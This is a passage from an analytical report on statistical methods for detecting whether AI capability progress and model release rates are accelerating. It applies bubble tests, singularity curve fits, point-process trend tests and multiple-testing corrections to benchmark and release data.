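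A test whose window always starts at the beginning of the series has trouble detecting a second bubble, because the first boom and crash dominate the estimate. *Testing for multiple bubbles* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2015) solves this with a generalized test, GSADF, that varies the start of the window as well as its end. An earlier version of the paper, *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013), compares GSADF with the fixed-start test, SADF, on a simulated series of 400 readings that contains several bubbles. The SADF statistic was 0.71, below even the 10% threshold of 1.19. The GSADF statistic was 8.59, far above its 1% threshold of 2.71.

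More windows also mean more chances for noise to look explosive. With 400 readings and a minimum window of 40, the 5% threshold is 1.50 for SADF and 2.21 for GSADF.

To date a bubble, the analyst finds, for each date, the largest ADF statistic among the windows that end there. The bubble starts on the first date when this value exceeds its threshold and ends when it falls back below, provided the episode has lasted a minimum time. None of the windows uses later data, so the method can run as a live monitor. However, a fixed 5% threshold at each date flags about 5% of all dates even when there is no bubble. The proof that the estimated start and end dates become accurate in long series requires the false-alarm rate to shrink towards zero.

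### What the tests found in share prices

Phillips and colleagues date the start of explosive growth in the NASDAQ index to mid-1995, about a year and a half before Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996.

The S&P 500 study used the ratio of prices to dividends in 1,680 months from January 1871 to December 2010. In the 2013 version, the GSADF statistic was 4.21, above the 1% threshold of 3.31. After 1900, the dating method found these episodes of at least six months:

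| Episode | Dates |
|---|---|
| Banking panic of 1907 | September 1907 to February 1908 |
| Crash of 1917 | August 1917 to April 1918 |
| Boom before the 1929 crash | November 1928 to September 1929 |
| Postwar boom | September 1954 to April 1956 |
| Boom before Black Monday | March 1986 to September 1987 |
| Dot-com bubble | July 1995 to August 2001 |
| Subprime crisis | October 2008 to April 2009 |

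The older SADF method detected only two episodes in the series, in 1879–80 and 1997–2001. A CUSUM monitor detected four before 1900 and two afterwards, and missed Black Monday and the subprime crisis.

GSADF's apparent success here is measured against a lenient standard, a list of well-known crises. At a 5% threshold, it would flag about 80 months in a series of this length even if there were no bubble. The method also flags crashes, as *Testing for explosive bubbles* (2022) notes, because a price that falls faster and faster also moves explosively away from its old level. The October 2008 alarm came during the crash, so it gave no warning. Frontier records cannot fall, so this confusion would not arise with AI data.

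The results also depend on the settings. The 2013 version used a minimum window of 36 months, while the published version used about 90 and dated fewer episodes. The results also vary with the number of earlier gains included in the equation. When Phillips and colleagues used significance tests to choose that number, GSADF raised false alarms in 38% of simulated series with 100 readings and 56% of those with 200, instead of the intended 5%. Fixing the number at three reduced the rate to about 2%.

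### The minimum window

The published paper sets the shortest window, as a share of a series with T readings, by this rule:

r₀ = 0.01 + 1.8/√T

With 40 readings, r₀ is 0.01 + 1.8/6.32, or 0.295, so the shortest window contains about 12 readings. At the frontier's pace of six records a year, 12 readings take two years. If progress became explosive, the shortest window ending a year later would still include a year of ordinary growth, which would dilute the evidence.

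| Series | Readings | Shortest window |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, monthly | 1,680 | about 90 |
| Example | 40 | 12 |
| Frontier records on the ECI since March 2023 | 18 | 8 |
| Frontier records since September 2024 | 13 | 7 |

With 18 records, the rule allows 66 windows, but they overlap heavily because each contains at least 44% of the data. The shortest windows, which have eight scores, are also too short for the recommended correction for short-run correlation. If each equation includes three earlier gains, eight scores provide only four equations, which is too few to estimate the five coefficients.

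### Why AI scores break the assumptions

The trend in AI scores is a more serious problem than the length of the series. The published thresholds come from random walks with almost no drift, which suits a ratio of prices to dividends. The ECI's frontier has risen about 37 points over 18 records, whereas random shocks of 1.5 points per record would typically move it about 6.

In a short random walk without drift, the ADF statistic is usually well below zero, so the threshold for a single test at the 5% level is roughly zero. With a strong, steady drift, the statistic is spread almost evenly around zero. A series with the ECI's drift and no acceleration would exceed the usual threshold, and so falsely signal, about 40% of the time. Tests that search over windows have the same problem because their thresholds also assume no drift.

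An analyst can fix this by simulating new thresholds from a random walk with the same drift, number of models and rule for picking records as the AI series. But the corrected test has little power. If the gain per record doubles smoothly over 18 records (ρ = 1.04), with shocks of 1.5 points, the standard error of ρ is about 0.035, so even a single test on the whole series would detect the change only about 30% of the time. A search over windows would need an even higher threshold.

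GSADF performs much better in simulations of share prices, but the task there is far easier. Phillips and colleagues report that it detected a bubble in about 80% of simulated series with 100 readings and a bubble lasting 10 of them. The simulated price wanders without any trend and then starts to grow by 6% a reading, so the test has to distinguish growth from no growth rather than fast growth from faster growth.

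Measurement error makes detection even harder, because a score that is too high by chance makes the next measured gain smaller. In a series with the ECI's spread, errors of 1.9 points lower the estimate of ρ by about 0.03, which would cancel most of the difference between a ρ of 1.04 and a ρ of 1.

Counting time in records can also hide acceleration. If companies set records twice as often and each record adds as much as before, progress per year doubles, but the gain per record doesn't change, so the test doesn't detect the speedup. Using quarterly scores avoids this, but there have been only 14 quarters from the release of GPT-4 to that of Claude Fable 5.

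Finally, a significant result would not show that growth keeps getting faster, because a single increase in the rate can also produce one. Suppose an index starts at 100 and gains 2 points in each of four quarters, then 4 points in each of the next four. The rate is constant before and after the change, so ρ is 1 throughout, but a regression over all eight quarters estimates ρ at 1.13, with an ADF statistic of 3.8. The bent lines fitted to the 2024 data could produce the same result. An analyst who wants to know whether the rate changed is better off testing for a break directly.

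One standard objection to bubble tests matters less for AI capabilities. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* warns that explosive prices can reflect explosive fundamentals, especially in young technologies. The test can't distinguish a justified high share price from a bubble. With capability scores, the analyst wants to detect explosive growth in the fundamentals themselves.

### Growth towards a critical date

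Another family of models describes growth that would become infinite, or infinitely steep, at a critical date t_c. The simplest is the power law A/(t_c − t)^q. Forecasters fitted hyperbolas of this form to METR's time horizons.

Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette developed a version for financial crashes, set out in *Crashes as Critical Points* (2000). In their model, traders imitate one another, and the risk of a crash grows as imitation spreads. Investors stay in the market only if prices rise fast enough to compensate for that risk. The logarithm of the price then follows

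ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ)

B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, so the price stays finite at t_c but its slope becomes infinite. A crash is most likely at t_c, though the bubble may end without one. The cosine adds oscillations that get faster as t_c approaches. They are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left, which is why the model is called log-periodic. If ω is 2π, the time left shrinks by a factor of 2.7 from one peak to the next, so peaks might come 24, 9, 3.2 and 1.2 months before t_c.

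Daily prices are frequent enough to show such oscillations, but AI records arrive only about every two months. The cycle from 9 months to 3.2 months before t_c would contain about three records, and the next cycle only one. A cluster of releases followed by a quiet period could look like an oscillation. There is also no reason to expect an oscillation in AI data, since the theory concerns investors who demand payment for the risk of a crash.

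The model has seven parameters, and critics object that such a flexible curve will fit almost any steep rise. Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette later rewrote the equation so that ordinary linear regression finds four of the parameters and only three require a difficult search. This makes the fits more stable, but the curve is just as flexible. George Chang and James Feigenbaum (2006) used Bayesian methods to study the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987. They found that the prices contained almost no information about the frequency of the oscillations, and that a model without oscillations did better unless the analysis also took the probability of a crash into account. A set of 18 AI records would contain even less information.

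Critics also suspect selective reporting, because a fit that pointed to a real crash is more likely to be published than one that failed. Sornette's group responded in 2009 with the Financial Bubble Experiment. They published digital fingerprints of their written forecasts and revealed the forecasts themselves six months later. This procedure prevents anyone from leaving out the failures, and forecasters who fit curves to AI data could easily copy it.

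### World population and output

The best-known critical date comes from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. In *Doomsday* (1960), they fitted a power law to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

In the formula, the population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, with a stated error of 5.5 years either way. For 7 October 2026, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

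In 1995, 35 years after the formula was published, its estimate of 5.8 billion people was still within about 2% of the true number. But the growth rate had peaked in the late 1960s and had been falling for a quarter of a century. By 1995 the formula implied growth of 3.1% a year, about twice the actual rate. The level of a series can stay close to a curve long after its growth rate has diverged from the curve's, so a singularity model should be tested on growth rates as well as levels.

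In *Finite-time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices* (2001), Johansen and Sornette found that population and economic output were both compatible with a singularity around 2052, give or take 10 years. They interpreted the peak in population growth around 1970 as the start of a transition to a new regime, which real systems reach before anything becomes infinite. This interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute, because a slowdown that contradicts the curve counts as a sign that the critical date is near.

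In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE. Earlier fits had mostly treated deviations from the curve as separate errors. In Roodman's model, each shock affects later growth, and the output is a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable over long periods and could collapse as well as surge.

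Estimates of t_c thus differ by two decades or more between studies, and they also change as new data arrive. World population now grows by a little over 0.8% a year. Under a power law with von Foerster's exponent, that rate implies a singularity more than a century from now, although the original date is only weeks away. An estimated date that gets later by more than a year each year is a sign that growth is no longer hyperbolic.

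The early data are the weakest part of these studies. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates for ancient times are largely guesswork, and that a few separate jumps in the growth rate could explain the record as well as a smooth hyperbola. Unreliable early estimates undermine claims about the shape of the curve, and therefore t_c, which depends entirely on the shape. The acceleration itself would remain even if the estimates were far off. If the population rose from 5 million to 200 million over 10,000 years, it grew by 0.04% a year on average. If the starting population was ten times smaller, the average rises only to 0.06%, still far below modern rates. AI analysts have a smaller version of this data problem, because models from before 2023 are poorly measured.

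### Testing for signs of a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus instead asked what else would have to change if computing and AI were about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. In his growth model, this acceleration happens if information technology can easily replace labour and other conventional inputs. Productivity growth should then speed up, capital should earn a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock.

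The tests mostly gave evidence against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth had not accelerated. The shares of capital and of information technology were rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that simple extrapolation put the threshold towards the end of the century or later.

This approach doesn't depend on the shape of one curve. It looks for several signs, any of which could be absent, so a positive result is harder to obtain by chance. Its weakness is that national accounts would show these signs only after AI had become a large part of the economy, and Nordhaus's data end before the current generation of AI systems. Analysts would need comparable measurements of AI research itself to get an earlier signal, such as whether AI systems are replacing researchers' labour and whether research output rises as this happens.

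## Are new models being released faster?

Companies release models more often than they did in 2023, but there is little sign that record-setting models have arrived faster since early 2024. Release dates don't measure how good the models are, so more frequent releases don't by themselves show that AI progress is accelerating.

### Tests for a rising rate

Statisticians treat a list of dates as a point process, a random series of events in time. The simplest is the constant-rate Poisson process, in which an event is equally likely on any day, whatever happened before. With an average of λ events a year, the probability of k events in t years is

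e^(−λt)·(λt)^k/k!

At six records a year, about the frontier's pace, 22% of quarters would have no record and 7% would have four or more, so a few busy months are weak evidence that the rate has increased.

If the rate is constant, the n events in a window of length T fall at random across it, and their average date should be near the middle. A rising rate moves the average towards the end. The Laplace trend test measures that shift:

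U = (mean event time/T − ½)·√(12n)

Times are measured from the start of the window. If the release rate is constant, each date's position, as a fraction of the window, has a variance of 1/12. U is therefore how far the average release date falls after the window's midpoint, in standard errors. A U above 1.645 indicates a rising rate, though a constant rate would produce a value that high about 5% of the time.

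The power-law process, or Crow–AMSAA model, sets the expected number of events by time t at a·t^b. The rate is constant if b = 1 and rises if b is larger. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* applies the model to machines under repair, where engineers hope for a b below 1 because the events are failures. The estimate is

b = n/Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the time of event i. To test for a constant rate, the analyst compares 2Σ ln(T/tᵢ) with a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, whose average is 2n. Late events have small logarithms, so an unusually low total suggests a speed-up. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, calls this the Military Handbook test.

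### Records since GPT-4

The author calculated the test results in this section, mostly from Epoch AI's table of scores as of 1 September 2026. For records, each window starts when the named model came out, and records set on the same day count as one.

| Start | End | Later records | U | Chance of a U this high at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 30 June 2026 | 17 | 2.22 | 1.3% |
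| Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 30 June 2026 | 16 | 0.63 | 26% |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 1 September 2026 | 17 | 1.76 | 4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 1 September 2026 | 16 | 0.11 | 46% |

In the first row, the window is 1,204 days long and the average record comes on day 789, or 65.6% of the way through. U is therefore 0.156 × √204, or 2.22. In the second row, the average record comes on day 465 of 852, only 54.5% of the way through.

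The power law gives a similar contrast. When the window starts at GPT-4 and ends in June, b is 2.0 (90% interval 1.3 to 2.9). When it starts at Claude 3 Opus, b is 1.1 (90% interval 0.7 to 1.6). The first fit also gives a rate of about ten records a year at the end of the window, although only eight appeared in the final twelve months.

Almost all the evidence for a speed-up comes from the 352-day gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If the 17 records in the first window were set at random times, the window would start with a gap that long only 0.3% of the time, but would contain one somewhere about 5% of the time. An analyst who notices the gap first and then starts the window there should use the 5% figure.

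GPT-4 is a natural starting point because the public index begins in 2023, but a window that starts with an exceptional model tends to begin with a long gap, since such a model is hard to beat. GPT-4 scored about 10 points above the backward extension of Epoch's trend for reasoning models. At that trend's rate of 14 points a year, the rest of the field would need almost nine months to close the gap. Starting at Claude 3 Opus has the opposite problem, because an analyst who does so is removing the quiet period after seeing the data. It is safest to report results from both starting points.

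The later window has too few records to rule out a speed-up. If the rate of records had doubled halfway through, the test would have detected it only about 30% of the time. The test would need about 72 records to reach 80% power, which is roughly a decade's worth at the recent pace.

Small changes in the scores also affect U. In a separate analysis that counted any lead, however small, Epoch AI found that no later model had led the index for more than 98 days and that the median lead was about seven weeks. In the edition of the index used in that analysis, Claude Fable 5 is slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro, so it doesn't set a record. Dropping it from the first window lowers U to 1.9. Requiring each record to beat the last counted one by at least a point leaves 13 records and a U of 1.8. Claude 3 Opus no longer counts under that rule because it beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points.

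Epoch's table lists 54 models released during the long gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so a shortage of new models does not explain the gap. None of the 54 set a record. In the 352 days to 30 June 2026, the table lists 66 models, eight of which set records. Releases rose by about a fifth, though this counts only models Epoch has scored.

### When releases come in clusters

Laboratories may release models in response to one another or before the same conference or holiday. Monthly release counts then vary more than they would under a Poisson process, which statisticians call overdispersion. A cluster of releases near the end of the window can look like a rising rate. According to *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (2018), Lewis and Robinson noted in 1974 that the Laplace test often indicated a trend where none could exist.

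The correction divides U by the coefficient of variation of the gaps, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes this as a test of a renewal process, in which gaps are independent and follow the same distribution, whatever its shape. The coefficient is 1 in a Poisson process. If it were 1.5, the uncorrected test would raise false alarms about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

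For the records since GPT-4, the coefficient is 1.1, and the correction lowers U from 2.2 to 2.0. For those since Claude 3 Opus, the coefficient is only 0.48, so records have arrived more regularly than in a Poisson process. That makes sense because each record raises the score that the next model has to beat. Here the correction raises U from 0.63 to 1.3, which is still not significant. Both corrections are approximate because the usual version of the test assumes that observation stops at an event rather than on a fixed date.

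A self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, models the responses directly:

rate at time t = μ + Σ α·e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over earlier releases. Each one raises the rate by α, and the effect fades at a speed set by β. On average, a release directly triggers α/β others. If α/β is 0.5, half of all releases are responses to earlier ones, and the total rate is twice μ. In a long series, the uncorrected Laplace test would then give false alarms about 20% of the time.

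Same-day launches by rivals are weak evidence of such responses, because chance alone would produce about as many. On 5 February 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch's table has 58 company launches in the 352 days to 30 June 2026, including six days on which two rivals launched models. Spreading the launches at random over weekdays would produce about six such days.

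Launches may still cluster over weeks. Between 5 and 25 February 2026, seven companies made nine launches, after one launch in the previous six weeks. Rivalry could explain this, but so could holidays. Distinguishing a Hawkes process, in which each launch temporarily makes others more likely, from a gradual rise in the baseline rate μ requires a series much longer than the clusters, and the record dates don't provide one.

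### Testing laboratories separately

A new competitor adds releases even if no existing company speeds up. In Epoch's data, xAI's first model dates from December 2024 and Moonshot's from July 2025. Testing each company separately avoids this problem. For each company, the next table covers the period from its first model in Epoch's data on or after GPT-4's release date to 30 June 2026. Multiple launches by a company on the same day count as one.

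| Company | Later launch days | U since its first model | U since 29 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Google | 23 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic | 18 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Lindqvist's pooled test combines these results by adding up the Military Handbook statistics and their degrees of freedom. It doesn't assume that the companies release at the same rate. For the full histories, the total is 85, compared with an average of 132 if every company's rate were constant. With constant rates, a total that low would occur about 1 time in 2,000. For the period since 29 February 2024, the total is 96, compared with an average of 116, and a total that low would occur about 9% of the time. The three companies therefore launch more often than in 2023, but the evidence for a further speed-up is weak and comes mainly from Anthropic.

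Even this test depends on what counts as a release. A company can divide one generation into several numbered versions or launch small and large models on different days. Epoch's table includes many minor versions and omits models with too few benchmark scores.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts only major releases, and finds 13 by Anthropic and 11 by OpenAI from the start of 2023 to June 2026. It concludes that these two are speeding up while Google, Meta and DeepSeek are not. Anthropic made six of its 13 releases in the last four of the 14 quarters, and OpenAI made five of its 11. At a constant rate, shares at least that large would occur about 14% and 18% of the time, so neither count is strong evidence by itself. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that the pattern could be due to more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often, rather than to AI systems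 speeding up research.

Combining more companies gives a much stronger trend. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted major text and reasoning models from seven laboratories:

| Period | Releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 days |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days |
| First half of 2026 | 23 | about 8 days |

If the releases were spread evenly within each period, U would be about 4.4. A result that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with some allowance for clustering. But the seven companies include xAI and Moonshot, so part of the increase comes from newer competitors rather than faster work at established companies.

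### Delayed and withheld launches

A company can have a model months before releasing it. In Epoch's lead-time data, o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. If o3 was already as good in December, using the earlier date would mean it set a record three days after o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro would no longer set a record, and the next record after o3 would come 172 days later. The test result would hardly change, with U falling from 2.2 to 2.1, but the timing of progress in early 2025 would look quite different.

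The delay between finishing a model and releasing it affects the release rate only when the delay changes. Suppose a company finishes one model a month, and its delay grows steadily from zero to three months over a year. The 12 models finished that year are released over 15 months, so the release rate falls by 20%. If the delay shrinks back to zero over the next year, the release rate rises to a third above normal, even though the company still finishes one model a month.

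*Real Option AI* (2025) offers a theory of why companies would release models unevenly. They can choose between cheap, reversible updates and more expensive changes that are harder to undo, and can stay silent while they wait. The theory predicts frequent small updates and long quiet periods that end in visible jumps. These jumps would reflect the companies' choices as well as the pace of research. Withheld models are harder to account for because outsiders often don't know when a company finished them or how good they are.

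### More records or bigger gains?

The speed of the frontier is the number of records per year multiplied by the average gain per record. The 16 records after Claude 3 Opus divide into two groups of eight:

| Period | Records a year | Points per record | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 to 10 June 2025 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 16.4 |
| 10 June 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Records became 28% more frequent in the second period, but the average gain per record fell by 29%, so the frontier rose slightly more slowly. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who looked only at the dates might still have reported a speed-up.

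More frequent releases can also make the same progress look smoother. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by 15 points a year. The public score rises in steps of 5 points if the developer releases a model every four months, and in steps of 1.25 points if it releases one every month. The long-run slope is the same, but the average lag between the best internal model and the best public one falls from two months to half a month.

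That shorter lag causes a one-time rise of 1.9 points in the average public score. If the company changes its schedule over six months, the daily best score appears to rise at about 19 points a year during that time, although research progress continues at 15. Epoch's interpolation between records is meant to avoid this level shift, but it doesn't remove the upward bias from lucky record scores.

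Frequent releases also complicate rules based on the gain between consecutive models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold that a company meets if its models' capabilities improve at five or more times a baseline rate between releases at least three months apart. If a company releases a model every two months, consecutive models are too close together to compare under this rule, so the proposal also allows comparisons with older models.

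The annual rate of improvement calculated from OpenAI's record-setting models depends on the interval used. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 49 days after GPT-5.4 Pro and scored 3.2 points higher, a rate of 24 points a year. The rate is 18 points a year when measured from GPT-5.2 Pro, the most recent OpenAI record-setter at least three months older than GPT-5.5 Pro. An error of one point in the gain changes the annual rate by 7 points over the shorter interval and by 3 points over the longer one.

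## What happens when many indicators are watched at once?

An analyst who watches many indicators will probably see at least one false alarm, even if progress hasn't sped up. With twenty independent indicators, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Agreement between indicators can also mislead, because related indicators tend to be wrong together. The ECI and METR's time horizon are closely related, so their agreement about a break in 2024 is weaker evidence than two independent breaks would be.

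### How the tests multiply

Watching twenty indicators usually means running far more than twenty tests, because the analyst also chooses a start date, a scale and a set of models. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a doubling time of seven months for METR's series since 2019 and four months since 2024. Epoch AI gets rates of about 8 and 15 points a year when it fits one line with a bend to the frontier, but 6 and 14 when it separates reasoning models from the rest.

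Even a careful study involves many such choices. Epoch AI compared eight curves using four measures, six ways of preparing the data and scoring the forecasts, and five forecast windows. That makes 120 comparisons, and it could have reported any of them as the main result. Choosing the six-month window in advance cut the number to 24.

Searching for the break date can raise the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test to 19%, as shown earlier. At that rate, twenty independent indicators would produce at least one false alarm 98.5% of the time.

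Correlation between indicators lowers the chance of at least one false alarm but makes false alarms cluster. If each pair of the twenty test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, that chance falls from 64% to about 34%. The average number of false alarms is still one, so when any occur, there are about three on average. Three simultaneous alarms from related indicators are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

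### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, m. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances, so the correction keeps it at or below 5% however the tests are related. Holm's method gives the same protection and can flag more indicators. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

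Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false alarms among all alarms instead. Their procedure ranks the p-values of the m indicators from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05·i/m. It then flags that indicator and every one with a smaller p-value.

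The table applies the three methods to ten invented indicators. The four that it leaves out have p-values between 0.21 and 0.87.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
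| 6 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, the analyst would flag six indicators. Bonferroni flags one, Holm flags two, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The third indicator misses its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold but is still flagged because the fourth meets its threshold.

The right method depends on the claim. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyse a trial of heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons, in which the p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095. That misses Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 but meets their threshold of 0.013 for a p-value of that rank. They argue that an overall judgement on a treatment can still be right if a few of the findings on its many endpoints are wrong. Similarly, a shortlist of AI indicators to investigate can still be useful if it includes a few false alarms. But if someone claims that AI progress has accelerated because one indicator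 out of ten shows a break, a single false alarm would remove the evidence for the claim, so Bonferroni or Holm is the better choice.

The false discovery rate is also easy to manipulate. If the analyst adds ten coding benchmarks that have obviously sped up, the threshold for the fifth indicator in the table rises from 0.025 to 0.0375, and that indicator now passes even though its data haven't changed. The analyst therefore has to settle the list of indicators before running the test.

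Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, and Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli later extended it to some kinds of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, they divide every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests. Only the first indicator in the table would then pass, so this version is stricter here than Holm's method.

### When new indicators keep appearing

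All these methods need the full list of p-values, but new AI benchmarks appear every few months. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, point out that research teams also test hypotheses without anyone keeping a central count. Much the same is true of AI forecasting, where anyone can download the public scores and post a trend line.

The simplest online method divides the 5% among successive tests in ever smaller portions. If the i-th test gets 0.05/(i(i + 1)), the portions add up to 5%, but the tenth test gets only 0.00045, so an indicator tested late has little chance of being flagged. Javanmard and Montanari offer two rules that relax the threshold after discoveries. LOND multiplies each portion by one plus the number of discoveries so far, so after two discoveries the tenth test gets 0.0014. LORD restarts the sequence after each discovery. If the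 eighth test produced a discovery, the tenth gets the second portion, 0.0083.

*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) distinguishes testing a growing list of hypotheses from testing one hypothesis repeatedly as data accumulate. AI monitoring involves both, since each indicator gets new readings and the list of indicators grows. The paper's solution is to feed the online rule p-values that remain valid whenever the analyst stops collecting data.

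Dependence is also a problem here, because the basic guarantees for LOND and LORD assume independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee for LORD to positive, local dependence, where a p-value can be related to recent ones but not to distant ones. AI indicators may not meet this condition, because a benchmark launched this year will often include the same models as one launched two years ago. Javanmard and Montanari give a stricter version of LOND for arbitrary dependence.

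### Joining weak signals

Sometimes the analyst has the opposite problem: several indicators hint at acceleration, but none is convincing alone. Fisher's method combines k p-values into

X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, X follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Four p-values of 0.10 give X = 18.4 and a combined p-value of 0.018, so four results that are each weak evidence of a change are fairly strong evidence together.

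Fisher's method only works here because four independent flukes are unlikely to coincide. If the four indicators were copies of one another, the true combined p-value would still be 0.10, and using the method at the 5% level would produce false alarms 14% of the time.

An analyst who knows the correlation can correct for it. The correction first turns each one-sided p-value into a z-score, the number of standard errors above zero. For two z-scores with correlation ρ, the combined score is

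(z₁ + z₂)/√(2(1 + ρ))

*A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) shows that adding two z-scores and dividing by the standard deviation of their sum gives the most powerful test when both measurements are equally precise. For k indicators with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the divisor becomes √(k + k(k − 1)ρ), and the indicators contain as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, any number of indicators contains less information than two independent ones.

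The relevant correlation is between the tests' errors, not the raw scores, which share a time trend. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks before removing the effect of release dates. If the errors were that correlated, the twelve benchmarks would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The true number of independent benchmarks is probably higher, but short series allow only a rough estimate.

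### Methods that don't need the correlation

Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, avoid estimating the correlation by turning each p-value into a draw from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with extremely heavy tails. With equal weights, the statistic and its p-value are

T = average of tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π)

p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

An average of Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw if the draws are either independent or identical. Liu and Xie prove that intermediate levels of correlation hardly affect the average's upper tail, assuming that each pair of underlying test scores is jointly normal. The approximation is best for very small p-values. Long, Li and colleagues (2021) show in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* that it also holds under weaker assumptions, which six common models of dependence satisfy.

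However, the Cauchy method combines weak evidence poorly. Four p-values of 0.10 give a combined value of 0.10. The smallest p-values dominate T, so the method works best when one or two indicators have strong evidence. It also has a problem with one-sided tests for acceleration, because a p-value of 0.99 from an indicator that has slowed down cancels a p-value of 0.01 from one that has sped up.

E-values, the payoffs from the kind of bet that e-detectors use, give a firmer guarantee. If nothing has changed, an e-value's expected value is at most 1 and its chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%. A likelihood ratio is an e-value if the analyst fixed both hypotheses beforehand. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other, because the expected value of an average depends only on each e-value's expected value.

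Multiplying e-values is more powerful but generally requires independence. For example, if two independent bets each pay 2 or 0 with equal probability, their product is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. If the second bet always has the same result as the first, the product is 4 half the time and averages 2, so it is no longer fair. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) shows that products remain valid under some forms of negative dependence, but AI indicators tend to err in the same direction.

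Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that no other way of combining e-values can give stronger evidence than averaging them, among rules that treat all the e-values alike and allow for any dependence between them. They recommend averaging when several teams analyse the same public dataset, as often happens with Epoch's scores. An analyst who can't decide between start dates could compute an e-value for each and average them, instead of picking a date after seeing the results.

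### Four correlated indicators

Suppose four indicators give one-sided p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7.

| Method | Combined p-value | Allows for the correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.001 | No |
| Sum of z-scores, assuming independence | 0.0003 | No |
| Sum of z-scores, corrected | 0.027 | Yes, if 0.7 is right |
| Cauchy | 0.025 | Approximately |
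| Bonferroni (four times the smallest) | 0.04 | Yes |
| Average of e-values | 0.35 | Yes |

Ignoring the correlation makes moderate evidence look overwhelming. The corrected figure also depends on the correlation, rising from 0.011 at a correlation of 0.4 to 0.039 at 0.9.

The e-value result is weak mainly because it relies on e-values converted from p-values. One of Vovk and Wang's formulas turns a p-value p into the e-value 1/(2√p), so even a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5. The four e-values average 2.9, which corresponds to a p-value of 1/2.9. Computing e-values directly from the data is better. If one index had a likelihood ratio of 34 in favour of a doubled rate, as in the earlier example of two typical quarters, and a related index had a ratio of 8, their average of 21 would pass the threshold of 20.

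### Do the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other?

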